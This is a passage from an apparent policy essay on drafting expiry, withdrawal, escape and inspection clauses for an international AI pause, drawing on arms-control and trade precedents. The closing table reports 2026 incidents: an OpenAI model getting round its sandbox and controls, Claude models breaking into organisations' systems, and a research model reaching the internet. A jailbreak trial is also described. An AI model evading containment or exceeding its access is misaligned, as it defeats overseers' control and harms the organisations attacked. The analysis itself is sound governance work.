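| Fixed time limit | It expires unless the parties extend it | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events | A state withdraws and gives its reasons | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | The AI already in use causes no serious harm for a time | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
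| Global AI project | Countries set up a joint, monitored project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | Safety research and society's defences are far enough advanced | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Later specification | The parties choose a condition during the pause | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

The best condition depends on how much weight each criterion gets. As a rough illustration, if a low grade is worth 1 point, a medium 2 and a high 3, and all four criteria count equally, the fixed time limit scores highest, with 9 points out of 12, despite its low grade for accuracy. Finke instead ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. If those have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, progress in preparedness scores highest, with 23 points out of 30, and the fixed time limit gets 19. Governments that fear AI less than Finke assumes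 would probably prefer the time limit.

Progress in preparedness is also the hardest condition to write down. Finke considers asking a council of experts how likely AI is to cause human extinction over the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. But the governments might be more or less cautious than the experts, or worry more about unemployment than about extinction. The experts could instead judge whether researchers had solved a list of specific problems, such as proving that a system cannot produce certain harmful outputs. Many developers think such proofs are out of reach, so a pause that depended on them might never end.

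A pause that ends when a model passes a practical test could end too soon. In a trial that Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers, and none of them succeeded on all ten test questions. After the test opened to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If a treaty had used the first result as its release condition, the parties would have lifted the pause because of a defence that soon failed.

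The other conditions also have weaknesses. If the pause ends only after a period without AI incidents, someone who wanted to prolong it could deliberately cause one. One database counted 370 incidents in 2025, so the parties would have to agree on how serious an incident must be to count, or the pause would never end. A period without serious incidents during a pause is also weak evidence that more powerful models would be safe. If the pause ends only when a particular country joins a joint project, that country can prolong it by refusing.

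### Five years, and what happens then

Finke recommends a five-year agreement that combines several of these conditions. At the start, the parties would set up an organisation to work out conditions for relaxing the cap. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Any state could withdraw because of extraordinary events with four months' notice.

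The idea of deciding the details later comes from the treaties on the ozone layer. In 1985, countries committed to research, and two years later they agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. Because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer was thinning, Finke would apply the limits from the first day and postpone only the release conditions.

He would let the organisation propose the conditions but leave the final decision to the parties, since some fear AI more than others and each could reject a condition it thought too lax or too strict. He doesn't say what happens if they agree on neither the conditions nor an extension. Since the agreement is supposed to end after five years, it would presumably lapse. A state that wanted to resume development could therefore reject every proposal and wait for the agreement to end.

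NATO has 32 members, so Finke's agreement would have 33 parties. If each had a 2 per cent chance of refusing an extension, the chance that all agreed would be 0.98^33, or 51 per cent. Finke suggests that a smaller group of signatories could decide, which would make an extension much more likely, but the United States and China would surely both be in that group.

Finke warns that developers who expected the agreement to lapse could also use its last years to prepare for a burst of development, and that everyone with an interest in the outcome would concentrate their lobbying on the date of the vote. A fixed cap would also have lost much of its force by then. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would, after five years, allow abilities that took about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP at signing. The parties would have to lower the cap during those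 five years to have much of a pause left to extend.

Finke bases his notice period on the time it takes to build a data centre. He imagines that a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a site for them. The fastest construction so far took about four months, so a signatory that gave four months' notice on the day construction began could resume large training runs when the rival's site opened. Finke notes that four months is shorter than most notice periods, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier study.

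The calculation assumes that the signatories notice the site and decide what to do about it immediately. If each step took a month, a state that then gave four months' notice would be free to train two months after its rival. A two-month notice period would let both start at the same time, but it would also give the remaining parties less time to persuade the departing state to stay. Governments that could reliably monitor chips outside the agreement would have more warning and could accept a longer notice period, as Finke acknowledges.

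### Expiry or continuation

The opposite default is a pause that continues until somebody lifts it. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement with no end date. Amending it would take a consensus of the Executive Council, so either the United States or China could keep the halt in force. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would let a majority of a 15-member council raise the limits on computing power but require every party to accept an amendment to the treaty itself. Its agency could also stop a particular training run until it considered the run safe, with no deadline for deciding.

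The earlier draft uses the reverse rule for emergencies. The head of the agency may tighten the limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. This division is sensible because an official who acts alone and in a hurry has to win support quickly, while a limit that the parties negotiated carefully stays in place.

If a pause expires by default, those who want to extend it have to make the case, and if it continues by default, those who want to end it do. The default should favour the less harmful mistake, following the same rule used to set the standard of evidence. A ban on systems far beyond human ability can reasonably continue until somebody makes a convincing case for lifting it, but a halt on every new model needs an expiry date.

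Expiry dates have a mixed record in arms control. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term and allowed an extension of up to five years. The two countries used all five in 2021, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The 1930 London naval treaty included a plan to avoid a gap between agreements. According to the text at the National Library of New Zealand, it would expire at the end of 1936, and the parties would meet in 1935 to replace it. They met, but Japan walked out, and only the United States, Britain and France signed the replacement. A planned conference gives countries a chance to renew limits but doesn't ensure that all of them will.

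The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a useful compromise. It had an initial term of 25 years, after which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, with no option to end it. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely. An AI agreement could copy this for its first few renewals. A party unhappy with the release conditions could then bargain over the length of the next term but could not end the pause by refusing to agree.

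A very short pause avoids much of the difficulty. The research group Forethought suggests that the United States commit in advance to stop frontier development for one month once an expert panel finds that AI is about to accelerate technological progress enormously. Other countries that verifiably paused could send delegates to a convention on the new dangers, and the convention could be extended if necessary. A leader more than a month ahead would keep its lead, but a month is very little time to draft treaties on weapons, democracy and the control of AI. A reader commented that some governments might accept the proposal only because they never expect to reach the threshold, and so might break their word when they did.

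### When a rival continues

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the pause worldwide, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The signatories to Finke's five-year agreement would therefore lose their lead before it ended unless they could slow down everyone else.

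MIRI proposes to do that. Its coalition would deny outsiders advanced chips and wait for their existing chips to break down or become obsolete. Members would get access to the coalition's computers, and poorer members would get help paying for monitoring. Countries that stayed out would face trade restrictions, and any that moved towards superintelligence could face sabotage or the destruction of its hardware. MIRI concedes that if other countries doubted they could stop such a project, they might drop the agreement and join the race. Governments that didn't want to risk a war over a data centre would need a milder response, such as the one the naval powers wrote in 1936.

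That year's treaty, which NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* reproduces in full, kept the 35,000-ton limit on battleships and cut their largest permitted gun from 16 inches to 14. The signatories knew that Japan might not follow, so they added two escape clauses.

Under Article 4, the gun limit would return to 16 inches if any party to the old Washington treaty had not accepted 14 inches by 1 April 1937 at the latest. Japan did not accept, so the limit went up. Nobody had to find out what Japan was building, because the condition depended only on whether every party had agreed by the deadline. The consequence was also limited, since battleships still could not carry guns larger than 16 inches.

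Under Article 25, if a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a warship that broke the main limits, each party could depart from those limits "if, and to the extent to which," it considered this necessary for its national security. It first had to tell the other parties exactly what it planned and why, and consult them on keeping the departures small. After three months it could go ahead, subject to anything they had agreed. Each party judged its own response, but the condition was a fact about the rival, and the treaty named nobody to establish it.

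By early 1938 there were many rumours about Japan's new battleships. Members of the British Parliament asked about ships of 43,000 tons (Hansard 1938, the official record of its debates), and Time reported 46,000. A telegram in the U.S. State Department archives shows that naval attachés in Tokyo had suspected ships of up to 50,000 tons before the treaty took effect.

On 5 February Britain, France and the United States asked Japan about its plans. Under the British note, printed in the Manawatu Standard's *Text of Notes* (1938), Britain would be "compelled to assume" that Japan was building or had authorised ships over the limit unless it received a satisfactory reply by 20 February. Japan answered on 12 February and refused to give the information or any assurances, as the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told Parliament two days later (Hansard).

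Japan argued that the powers could not infer from its refusal to supply information that it was building oversized ships. According to Papers Past's *Details Refused*, a newspaper report of the reply, Japan "sees no logical reasoning" in that assumption. Noda, a spokesman, told reporters that countries with smaller resources need more secrecy because they depend more on special types of warship (Evening Star (1938)). These points were reasonable, since Japan had not signed the treaty and had no duty to disclose anything.

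The U.S. State Department (1938) also had doubts. On 8 March it told its embassy in London that using Article 25 was "open to serious objection" because there was no "completely convincing evidence". It still wanted to be free to build larger ships, preferably with no upper limit. On 30 June the three powers signed a protocol that raised the limit for battleships to 45,000 tons. The British government had wanted a lower figure and said it would build nothing above 40,000 tons for the time being (Hansard). So the consultation produced a new ceiling, even though the United States, the largest naval power in the Pacific, had preferred none.

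The powers had guessed correctly that Japan was breaking the limit, but not by how much. The Yamato, which Japan had begun building in November 1937, displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried 18.1-inch guns, well beyond even the attachés' estimate. A refusal to answer may show that a rival has something to hide without showing how large the violation is. If an AI agreement raised its compute cap in response to a refusal, the parties would have the same difficulty deciding how far to raise it.

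Refusing an inspection is stronger evidence of guilt when innocent countries rarely refuse. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival is hiding a forbidden training run, and that a guilty rival would refuse an inspection 95 per cent of the time. If half of innocent rivals would also refuse, to protect military or commercial secrets, a refusal raises the chance of guilt only to 32 per cent. If only a tenth of innocent rivals would refuse, it rises to 70 per cent. The parties can make a refusal more informative by asking every country the same limited questions on a regular schedule, since a country that normally answered would then have to explain why it had stopped.

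The three-month wait suited battleships, which took years to build. In AI it would use up half of the six-month lead that Scher and colleagues estimate. An AI version should be faster, perhaps with two weeks of consultation, during which the parties could prepare a training run but not start it. It should also keep departures limited, so that one undeclared data centre abroad would raise the cap by a fixed step instead of ending the pause.

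### What OpenAI and Anthropic do about rivals

AI companies have written clauses about rivals into their own policies. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and announce the change. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Lowering the required safeguards could also let the company end a halt at the Critical level sooner.

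OpenAI's reason is that safeguards achieve less once the same dangerous ability is available elsewhere, because a criminal whom OpenAI turns away can use the other model. These conditions are stricter than a plain right to match a rival, and the public announcement resembles the notice under Article 25. But OpenAI decides whether the conditions hold, and it has no duty to wait or consult anyone.

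OpenAI's promise to be more protective than the least careful developer also sets only a relative minimum. If that developer has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could keep its promise with very few. Other companies could then cite OpenAI to justify weakening their own. Each step might look too small to matter, but if ten companies in turn each raised the total risk by 2 per cent, it would rise by about 22 per cent.

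Anthropic has given itself more discretion over whether to pause. Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it pledged to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, but it made exceptions for what other developers did. The 2023 version allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless actor, and later versions said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent protection. Since the rewrite of February 2026, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

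The argument has support from MIRI, which wants development to stop but thinks a halt by the leading country alone would most likely fail. The new policy may also be more honest, since a company that privately expected to break its promise under pressure would mislead the public by leaving the promise in place.

Critics reply that the conditions in such policies are so easy to escape that the promise means little, as the writer at techtrenches.dev said of Anthropic's later pledge to slow down only if its rivals did. The February rule has a more specific flaw. Only one company at a time can have a significant lead over all its competitors, so if every developer adopted the rule, at most one would pause at a time, and if the leaders were two months apart, probably none would. All of them could follow their policies while dangerous development continued. The earlier pledge's exceptions were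 narrower, so employees and regulators had a clearer standard to hold the company to.

A better condition would depend on what rivals do. Each company could promise to stop as long as an auditor confirmed that a named list of competitors had stopped, and could resume only after the auditor found that one had continued. A small lead would then no longer be an excuse for refusing to pause. Such an agreement would need protection from antitrust law.

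### Leaving a treaty, or suspending it

Most arms control treaties have an escape clause vaguer than any of these. A state may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. Notice periods vary by treaty.

| Agreement | Notice |
|---|---|
| NPT, Biological Weapons Convention, New START | Three months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days |
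| Finke's proposal | Four months |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, START | Six months |
| Outer Space Treaty, Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, MIRI's draft | 12 months |

Finke's appendix gives the NPT's notice period for withdrawal as six months, but Article X requires three. North Korea announced its withdrawal in March 1993 and suspended the announcement in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it declared that it was leaving, and claimed that it could do so the next day because only one day of notice remained. Many parties don't recognise the withdrawal. An AI agreement should specify that a state that cancels or suspends its notice must serve the full notice period again before it can withdraw.

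The United States left the ABM Treaty with much less legal controversy. In December 2001 President Bush gave the required six months' notice. He argued that the treaty, which limited defences against long-range missiles, kept the government from protecting Americans against terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles. The danger he cited came from outside the treaty, not from cheating by Russia, the other party. Finke worries about the same situation. The treaty's wording covered this danger because each party decided for itself what counted as extraordinary.

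Finke would leave out a withdrawal clause if every country able to develop frontier AI had joined. He supports this partly with the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, but that is an odd example, since its parties could end it with two years' notice and without giving a reason, as Japan did.

MIRI's proposed agreement allows withdrawal, but on severe terms. During the 12-month notice period, a departing state would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and afterwards it could still face military action if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say they have found no real precedent for such terms, and they acknowledge that sanctions failed to stop North Korea. A state that wanted to leave because a rival was cheating would have to disarm first, so it would probably break the agreement, openly or secretly, without giving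 notice.

If an agreement has no suitable clause, states have to rely on general treaty law, most of which is in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The United States has never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law. Under Article 60, a serious breach by one party can allow the others to suspend or end the treaty. In an agreement with many members, a single state may suspend its own duties if the breach radically changes everyone's position, as a secret training run by a leading power probably would. It normally has to notify the others and give them three months to object, except in urgent cases. Article 60 covers only breaches by parties, so it does not apply to a rival that never joined.

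Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks that an outsider gaining a realistic chance to overtake the signatories could qualify. This seems doubtful, because the article applies only to changes the parties did not foresee, and anyone negotiating an AI pause today would foresee this possibility. Judges also read the article narrowly. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to use it to end a treaty on building dams on the Danube. Drafters who want a release when an outsider continues should therefore write it into the agreement.

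Agreements also need rules for suspension, which can do more harm than withdrawal. In February 2023 Russia announced that it was suspending New START, alleging American violations. The treaty provided for withdrawal but not for suspension, and the United States called the move legally invalid. Russia said it would still respect the limits on its weapons, but it stopped accepting inspections and exchanging data. The limits nominally remained for three more years, but the United States had only its own intelligence to check Russia's compliance.

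A similar move in an AI agreement would be worse, because satellites can count missile silos but cannot tell whether a data centre is training a model or answering customers. Ending the suspension also would not undo its effects, since a model trained in the meantime would still exist. The agreement could deal with this by tying the limits to the inspections. If a party shut out inspectors, then after 30 days the others could treat it as having left the agreement and respond as they would to any other rival that continued.

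## Guarding against misuse and disuse

Parties can misuse a clause by invoking it for the wrong reasons, or let it fall into disuse by never invoking it. Both problems depend largely on the consequences for the party that invokes it. If a government can suspend its duties without consequence, it will do so whenever they become inconvenient, and if raising an alarm would do it serious harm, it will probably keep quiet.

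### Why an escape should cost something

Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, explain why governments put escape clauses in trade agreements and attach a penalty to using them. Leaders who promise low tariffs don't know which industries will demand protection later, or how strongly. An escape clause lets a leader under sudden pressure suspend the promise for a while, accept a penalty and then resume it, instead of having to either resist the pressure or break the agreement. Other countries tolerate this because they may need the same relief one day.

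In their model, each country chooses every year between complying, accepting a penalty to invoke the clause, and cheating, which ends the agreement for good. Suppose the agreement is worth 3 units a year to a country, and the country values each year at 80 per cent of the year before. If it cheats, it loses the future years, which are worth 3 × 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 12 units.

Suppose breaking the rule also brings an immediate gain of 2 units in an ordinary year, 7 in a hard year and 15 in a crisis. A country that invokes the clause gets that gain minus the penalty, and a country that cheats gets it minus 12. The table shows the country's best choice and its net gain over complying.

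| Penalty for invoking | Ordinary year | Hard year | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invoke (+1) | Invoke (+6) | Invoke (+14) |
| 5 | Comply | Invoke (+2) | Invoke (+10) |
| 14, or no clause | Comply | Comply | Cheat (+3) |

With a penalty of 1, the country invokes the clause every year and the agreement restrains nobody. The agreement's future would then be worth much less than 12, so the real result would be even worse. With a penalty of 14, the first crisis ends the agreement. If a crisis comes in one year out of 20 on average, the agreement has a 64 per cent chance of ending within 20 years. Any penalty between 2 and 12 avoids both outcomes.

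Nobody has to force the country to pay, because losing the agreement would be worse for it than paying. An international body only has to confirm the payment and tell the other countries. Rosendorff and Milner also argue that an escape clause makes an agreement easier to sign, since negotiators fight less over terms they can later suspend. Their model assumes two identical countries, however. They expect a government more vulnerable to lobbying to want a lower penalty, so real negotiators would have to bargain over its size.

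Rosendorff and Milner note that arms control treaties often allow withdrawal but rarely a temporary escape. They suggest that leaders face fewer sudden domestic pressures over weapons than over trade. The pressures over an AI pause would probably be closer to those over trade, because companies with customers and investors would lobby against the pause for as long as it lasted.

The model assumes that the gain from an escape ends when the escape does, which fits AI badly. When a country lifts an emergency tariff, its advantage mostly ends, but an AI model trained during an escape still exists afterwards. If the ordinary year's gain of 2 continued every year, it would be worth 2 / (1 − 0.8), or 10 units, instead of 2. The penalty would then have to lie between 10 and 12 to prevent casual use without driving anyone out of the agreement, and negotiators are unlikely to hit such a narrow range.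 They could widen it by requiring a party that ends its escape to delete what it trained or share it with the others. Deletion would be hard to verify, and sharing would spread the ability that the pause was meant to contain.

Governments can also protect themselves against an uncertain future by limiting how long a treaty lasts. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos, 2005) studied a random sample of agreements and found that states were more likely to set an end date when they faced more uncertainty and disliked risk more, and less likely when a limited term had significant drawbacks. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2020) reports that the typical agreement has an end date, including over 80 per cent of economic agreements but only just over half of environmental ones. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that the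 institutions already in place when states negotiate also have a significant effect.

An end date lets every party leave without accusing anyone, but it releases them all at once. An escape clause lets one party step out while the others continue. Rosendorff and Milner think that renegotiating a whole agreement is more burdensome than using an escape clause and succeeds less often. An AI pause could combine an end date with an escape clause, since a government under moderate pressure might wait for a renewal date a few months away when it would not wait five years.

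### Why governments avoided the trade safeguard

Under the original trade safeguard rules, a country that raised a tariff in an emergency had to compensate the exporters it hurt, usually by lowering other tariffs, or accept retaliation. Rosendorff and Milner count 150 uses of this clause between 1950 and 1994. They also count more than 2,000 uses after 1970 of antidumping duties, which are extra tariffs on goods that a foreign company sells at an unfairly low price.

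Antidumping duties were meant for a different problem, but they gave an industry much the same protection without the compensation. Governments also pressed exporters to limit their own sales "voluntarily". Exporters often agreed because the shortage raised prices and they kept the extra money.

In 1995 the new WTO rules banned these voluntary limits and removed the duty to pay compensation for the first three years of a safeguard if imports had risen in absolute terms. Bown (2002) reports in *Why are safeguards under the WTO so unpopular?* that governments still took only 20 safeguard measures in about five years, compared with 333 antidumping measures in the first three of those years.

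Bown argues that governments still found antidumping duties more attractive than safeguards. A safeguard normally applies to exporters from every country, whereas an antidumping duty can target one country and blame it for unfair trade. A government that lost a dispute over a dubious antidumping duty could sometimes settle by refunding the duty. Making a clause easier to use therefore does little if parties have an even easier way to get the same result. An AI company with a formal right to resume training could prefer to relabel the run as safety research.

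Governments that did use the safeguard usually lost when others challenged it. In almost every dispute they failed to show that the surge in imports came from unforeseen developments, a test that appears in the 1947 agreement but not in the newer one. The first successful defence of a general safeguard before a WTO panel came only in September 2021, when the United States won a case that China had brought over solar products, according to USTR's *WTO Panel Rejects China’s Solar Safeguard Challenge* (2021). (USTR is the American trade office, which defended the case.)

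A strict test did not prevent misuse either. The United States put safeguard tariffs on steel in March 2002, lost the final appeal in November 2003 and withdrew the tariffs the next month. They had protected American steelmakers for about 20 months, and WTO rules did not require the United States to compensate anyone for that period. The test was strict enough to discourage governments that cared about winning a dispute, but the ruling came too late to stop a government that only wanted temporary protection.

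### Inspections that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a right to demand an inspection of any suspicious site, and its voting rules make such a demand hard to block. Even so, no member had asked for one between 1997, when the treaty took effect, and July 2025, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). (The OPCW is the body that enforces the treaty.)

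Yet by 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the treaty, and Cuba had accused the United States. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) gives three considerations that would influence any request for a challenge inspection: politics, the need to protect intelligence sources, and fear that the accused state would demand an inspection in return.

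The likely result is also discouraging. Inspectors have 84 hours, and Tucker thinks they are unlikely to find a "smoking gun", though they may find a pattern of discrepancies. Suppose an accuser is 80 per cent sure that a site is illegal, and that an inspection exposes an illegal site 40 per cent of the time. The inspectors would then find nothing 68 per cent of the time. After such a result, the accuser should still be 71 per cent sure, but the accused would announce that the inspection had cleared it.

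In April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma, a US-led coalition bombed Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead. The governments were confident enough to use force, so weak evidence probably wasn't why they didn't use the inspection clause.

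Members have instead investigated through special OPCW missions, which have gone to Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, Malaysia, Germany and Britain. In some cases, such as the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, the host government asked for help, so nobody had to accuse it. These missions probably made challenge inspections less necessary, but they are a poor substitute when a government wants to hide something on its own territory.

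The unused procedure has also become harder to use. The OPCW still trains inspectors for it every year, but by May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not named the airport or other point of entry where a team could arrive, and 107 had given no information on radio frequencies. An AI agreement that allows emergency inspections should include a yearly rehearsal, partly to find such gaps. Several countries have held trial chemical inspections, but with teams of about ten people, which Tucker considers too few for a large site.

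Nuclear inspectors have a similar power, called a special inspection, for when routine visits leave doubts. Most accounts, including one from Harvard's Belfer Center, list only two uses. Romania's case in 1992 was easy because the new government had invited the inspectors to examine the previous regime's plutonium experiments. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Nuclear Inspection*, published that year, counted about half a dozen special inspections over 20 years. The earlier ones were presumably at sites governments had already declared, because the IAEA wrote that it had never used the measure at an undeclared site before North Korea.

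Routine samples had not matched North Korea's account of its plutonium, and American intelligence had found two camouflaged sites that might hold nuclear waste. The IAEA first asked for an informal visit, which it thought would be "less dramatic than a special inspection". When that failed, it formally requested access on 9 February 1993. North Korea refused. In a memorandum circulated by the United Nations (1995), it argued that the sites were military and that opening them would amount to disarming itself.

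On 12 March, 31 days after the request, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board found it in breach on 1 April and referred the case to the Security Council, according to the IAEA's chronology. The request partly worked, because the refusal gave the board clear grounds to act. But the inspectors never got the access they had asked for, and North Korea later built nuclear weapons.

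The Carnegie Endowment (2009) argues that this crisis left the IAEA reluctant to request special inspections again, even in cases such as Syria, where Carnegie thinks a request was clearly justified. *UN nuclear agency mulls more 'special inspections'* (Mail & Guardian, 2010) reports that the agency's head of inspections said he wanted to "lower the threshold" for special inspections and treat them as a normal tool. No later use of the power is publicly known. When inspectors use a power only in the worst cases, a request becomes an accusation, and the target has more reason to refuse.

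### Who would pay for an AI pause

A company that pauses because of its own warning bears the whole loss from pausing, but everyone shares the benefit. Suppose one of three developers finds a real danger in its new model. If it pauses, it will lose 6 units but spare each of the three, including itself, an expected loss of 4. The pause would save the group 12 units but save the company only 4, which is less than it would lose, so a company that considers only its own interests will continue.

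A clause that starts a pause after a bad test result could also penalize developers for testing, because those that test least will have the fewest pauses. A developer that reports a bad result honestly may also have to explain it to investors while its rivals say nothing.

An accuser would have difficulty showing how it knows about a violation. Evidence of a secret training run would probably come from an employee, an intercepted message or hacking the company's computers. Revealing this evidence could expose the employee or allow the company to close the gap in its security, and a government that had hacked a rival's laboratory would have to admit it. The United States and China would also each expect that if they requested an inspection, the other would request one in return, at laboratories that hold valuable commercial and military secrets.

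### Making it easier to raise an alarm

Inspectors could visit data centres on a routine schedule, so that a visit does not imply suspicion. Suppose they make ten visits a month to 100 declared sites, choosing eight at random and two because of tips. An operator that was visited would know only that there was a one in five chance that somebody had reported it, which would also help protect the source. The random visits alone would give each site about a 63 per cent chance of being inspected at least once a year.

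The North Korean case shows that routine visits can produce the first solid evidence. Their main weakness is that the suspicious sites were not on the list of declared sites, and any visit to an undeclared building amounts to an accusation. Companies would also object that inspectors might learn their secrets. British trial inspections of government sites suggest that this problem is manageable, because inspectors could have some access to even the most sensitive buildings if the hosts prepared carefully.

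A second remedy is to make the first steps automatic, so that no government has to decide to raise the matter. If a site's electricity use or chip count passed an agreed level, the agreement's secretariat would have to ask for an explanation within a week, and the operator would have to preserve its records. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a milder version, which a government must start. A member can ask the council to clarify a doubtful situation and, if the doubt remains after 60 days, request a special session of all the members.

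The first steps have to be small because they will produce many false alarms, but small steps can go on indefinitely. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that in November 2026 the IAEA was still urging Iran to take "incremental steps" towards readmitting inspectors, who had not had access to key sites since June 2025. Military attacks on those sites make the case unusual, but a gradual process still gives a reluctant party time. An AI agreement should therefore set a date on which an unanswered question becomes, without a further vote, a formal inspection request.

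### Reviewing decisions afterwards

The parties could also let a member act first, then have a reviewer judge its decision. This would suit an escape clause, because a government that believes a rival is cheating won't wait for a court. The reviewer could order a government that had acted in bad faith to pay a penalty or give up some of its permitted computing power.

Trade disputes show how slow review can be. The American solar tariffs took effect in February 2018, and the WTO panel ruled on them three and a half years later. A review under an AI agreement would need to finish within weeks, while the other parties could still limit the lead gained by the country that invoked the escape clause.

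The reviewers' test would also affect how often members used the clause. If reviewers penalised every honest mistake, members would avoid the clause, as governments avoided the trade safeguard. Under a gentler test, reviewers would check whether the member had disclosed its evidence and could reasonably have believed it. That would protect honest members better but make false claims easier to defend.

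Once a year, outside evaluators could also review every case in which a test result or incident nearly met the trigger condition but nobody invoked the clause, and publish the reasons. A company that had ignored several warnings would then have to explain itself even if none of them had led to harm. The evaluators would need the company's records, though, and a company that expected such a review might keep fewer of them.

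### Protecting employees who speak up

Employees often know about a danger before any inspector does. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a serious danger to the authorities. It mainly protects staff responsible for assessing or managing severe safety incidents, so an engineer who came across a hidden training run while doing other work might not qualify. An international agreement could cover everyone who works on the models, including contractors, and let them report directly to its secretariat.

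Legal protection works only where courts enforce it. An employee in a country whose government had ordered the secret training would take an enormous risk by contacting a foreign body. Even at an American company, managers could often identify the source if only five people knew about the run. Rivals or angry former employees might also send false reports. A tip should therefore lead to a check rather than directly to a pause. The check should preferably be one of the unexplained visits on the routine schedule.

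### Paying companies that pause

The most direct way to address the cost of pausing is for others to share it. In the example with three developers, suppose the two rivals each paid 1.5 units to the one that paused. The pausing company would gain 1 unit overall, and each rival would still gain 2.5. Payments totalling between 2 and 6 units would make it worthwhile to pause for a real danger but not for a false alarm, since a pause that prevented nothing would still cost the company 6.

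The rivals could compensate the pausing company with computing power instead of money, for example by lending it chips that it could use only to serve customers or do safety research. This would help replace lost business without speeding up its next model. Auditors would have to check how the company used the borrowed chips. Because these would free its own chips for training, the pause would have to cover all its training, including runs on its own machines.

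Each rival would prefer the other to pay, so the parties would need to collect the money in advance, perhaps in proportion to each company's computing power. Any joint fund would also need protection from antitrust law. The hardest problem is that a company could claim money for a pause it was going to make anyway. If a shortage of chips had already delayed its next model, a pause might cost it only 1 unit, and it could collect 3 by reporting a weak warning as a serious one. An outside evaluator would have to confirm the warning before the fund paid, so a company with a real warning might have to pause before knowing whether it would be paid.

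## A sample clause tested against the AI pauses of 2026

Between June and November 2026, AI companies and the US government stopped or postponed some part of advanced AI work at least eight times. No agreement required these pauses, but they show what makes people stop without being forced to and what they accept as a reason to resume, so a drafter can use them to test a clause.

| Pause | What set it off | Who decided | On what evidence | How long | What ended it |
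|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | A national security concern, unspecified | US Commerce Department | Undisclosed | At most 80 days for Fable 5 | Unclear |
| Internal use of an OpenAI model built for long tasks, disclosed 20 July | The model got round its sandbox and other controls | OpenAI | Behaviour in monitored use | Not stated | New monitoring, tested on replayed cases |
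| Anthropic's cyber evaluations and riskier training environments, summer | Claude models broke into three organisations' systems | Anthropic | A review of test records | Several weeks for training environments | Real-time blocking, stronger isolation, rules for outside testers |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models, summer | The attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI | Its own investigation | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
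| Some OpenAI work on Astra, 7 August | A possible Critical rating in cybersecurity | OpenAI | A few days of tests and expert opinion | Many tasks still on hold on 18 August | Each task's move to stricter security |
| Training and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models, 20 September | A research model reached the internet | OpenAI | The incident itself | 11 days | Repairs, and a ban on live internet access in training |
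| Rollout of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Researchers' safety concerns | OpenAI | Internal | Open-ended | No end announced |
| Anthropic's general releases and its next pretraining run, 30 November | No incident | Anthropic | None stated | At least six weeks for pretraining | Anthropic's own review in January |

### What set the pauses off

Only one of the eight pauses followed a threshold written in advance. On 7 August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in its Preparedness Framework, so it stopped the Astra work that did not yet meet its new security rules. This fell short of the halt to all further development that the framework prescribes for a Critical model, but OpenAI had not yet confirmed the rating.

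Four pauses followed an incident, and three followed neither an incident nor a threshold. The count depends partly on how OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning is classified. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. Two weeks later, OpenAI linked the pause to the attack alone. Based on the paper, one could count two pauses for thresholds and three for incidents.

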